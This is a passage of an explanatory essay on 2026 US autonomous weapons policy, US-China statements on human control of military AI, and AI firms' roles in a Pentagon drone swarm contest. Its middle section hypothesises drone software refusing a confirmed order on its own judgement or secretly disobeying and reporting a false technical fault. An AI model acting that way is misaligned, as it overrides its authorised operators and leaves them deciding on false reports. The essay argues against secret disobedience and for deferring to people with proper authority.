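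On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged the Pentagon to use the update to tighten its definitions. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text appears to have become public by early December.

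Hegseth has also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress doesn't pass the necessary law. These powers cover how the military buys drones and organises its forces, not what a drone may decide. Still, a headquarters that buys the systems could strongly influence their default limits.

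### What Washington and Beijing said

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later said that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

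These versions would require very different things. If people must be involved in every military decision, somebody has to take part when a drone picks a hiding place. If the rule covers only the launch of major operations, a general could approve one and leave the rest to software. "Involved" could also mean approving decisions, being able to veto them, or setting the limits.

Xi called for the United States and China to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump opposed global regulation at the same gathering. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military agreement would work.

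Definitions also affect what such promises mean. Enemark observed in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that Britain's old definition of an autonomous system seemed to cover only highly sophisticated systems that might emerge in the future. The British government presumably had such systems in mind when it promised not to develop lethal autonomous weapons.

### When a machine should question or decline an order

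Software that can work out the purpose of an order may also detect that the order no longer serves that purpose. Suppose the operator tells Drone 3 to pass Line Bravo at ten past four, while the helicopters are still in the valley. The software could respond in several ways.

| Response | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Question the order | "Helicopters have the valley until half past four. Cross now?" | The operator |
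| Report a problem | "Drone 3 has too little battery to cross and return" | The operator, with new information |
| Decline for lack of authority | "Only the company commander can lift Line Bravo. Send a request?" | The company commander |
| Refuse on its own judgement | The drone stays even after the company commander confirms the order | The software |
| Disobey secretly | The drone stays and reports a technical fault | The software, without anyone knowing |

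A machine that asks, reports a problem or refers the order to someone with more authority leaves the decision with people. Armies should want this, and Directive 3000.09 already requires weapons to stop or ask in some cases. A drone that declines an order for lack of authority is still obeying, because it is following a limit set earlier by someone with the right to set it.

Refusing a confirmed order is harder to justify, but soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and a force of machines that carried out every order would lose that check. However, Milli and colleagues showed that a robot whose model leaves out something people care about will mistake good orders for errors. A general-purpose language model might also refuse a lawful order because it resembles something its developers trained it to avoid. Refusal can also be dangerous, since a drone that won't watch the ford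 leaves the convoy exposed.

For unarmed drones, a sensible rule would be for the software to object once, give its reason, and then do what a person with the proper authority decides. The case for letting software hold back is stronger with weapons, because people can usually correct a delayed attack more easily than a wrongful one. The software could withhold force until a second person confirms the order, although troops who need defending could die during the delay. There is no comparable case for disobeying secretly. If the software falsely reports a fault in Drone 3, the operator will make the next decision on false information, and nobody will know that the software made a judgement that may need correcting.

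### Where companies draw the line

OpenAI's role in the orchestrator challenge is reportedly limited to translating spoken orders. Bloomberg's sources said its technology would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting. Several defence officials want a similar limit on generative AI generally, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. SpaceX and xAI, by contrast, were reportedly working together on the entire project, whose later phases include finding and engaging targets.

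Anthropic also submitted a proposal while it was negotiating with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). The Decoder reports that the company wanted guarantees that its models would not be used for domestic surveillance, or to control autonomous weapons without adequate human oversight. The Pentagon rejected those restrictions and insisted that it could use commercial AI in any way US law allowed. In late February Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from doing business with Anthropic. The bid may have been consistent with Anthropic's position, because the challenge asked for software that people could supervise, but that depends largely on what counts as "adequate" oversight. The two sides also disagreed about whether a model's maker or its military user should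 set the limits on its use.

### Whether translation can stay separate from decision

A limit like OpenAI's works only if translating an order is separate from deciding what to do. The two are separate when an order is as precise as "echelon left", which names one formation, so any competent translator would produce the same instruction. But in the bridge order, "crossed" could mean more than one thing, and whoever picks the meaning also decides when the drones return.

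An army could test whether a translator is making command decisions by giving the same order to several competent translators, human or machine. If all their versions lead to the same plan, the translator has decided nothing important, but if the plans differ, whoever picks one has made part of the decision. Even a single noun can require such a choice. When an operator says "follow the truck by the ford" and there are two trucks, the translator chooses which one the drone follows. In an armed system, the same step could select a target, even if the model's contract gave it no authority over targeting and another program controlled the weapon.

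The translator can leave such choices to the operator by asking which truck is meant and issuing no instruction until it gets an answer. If an enemy jams the radio, the drones must either follow a rule that a person set before launch or act on the translator's choice.
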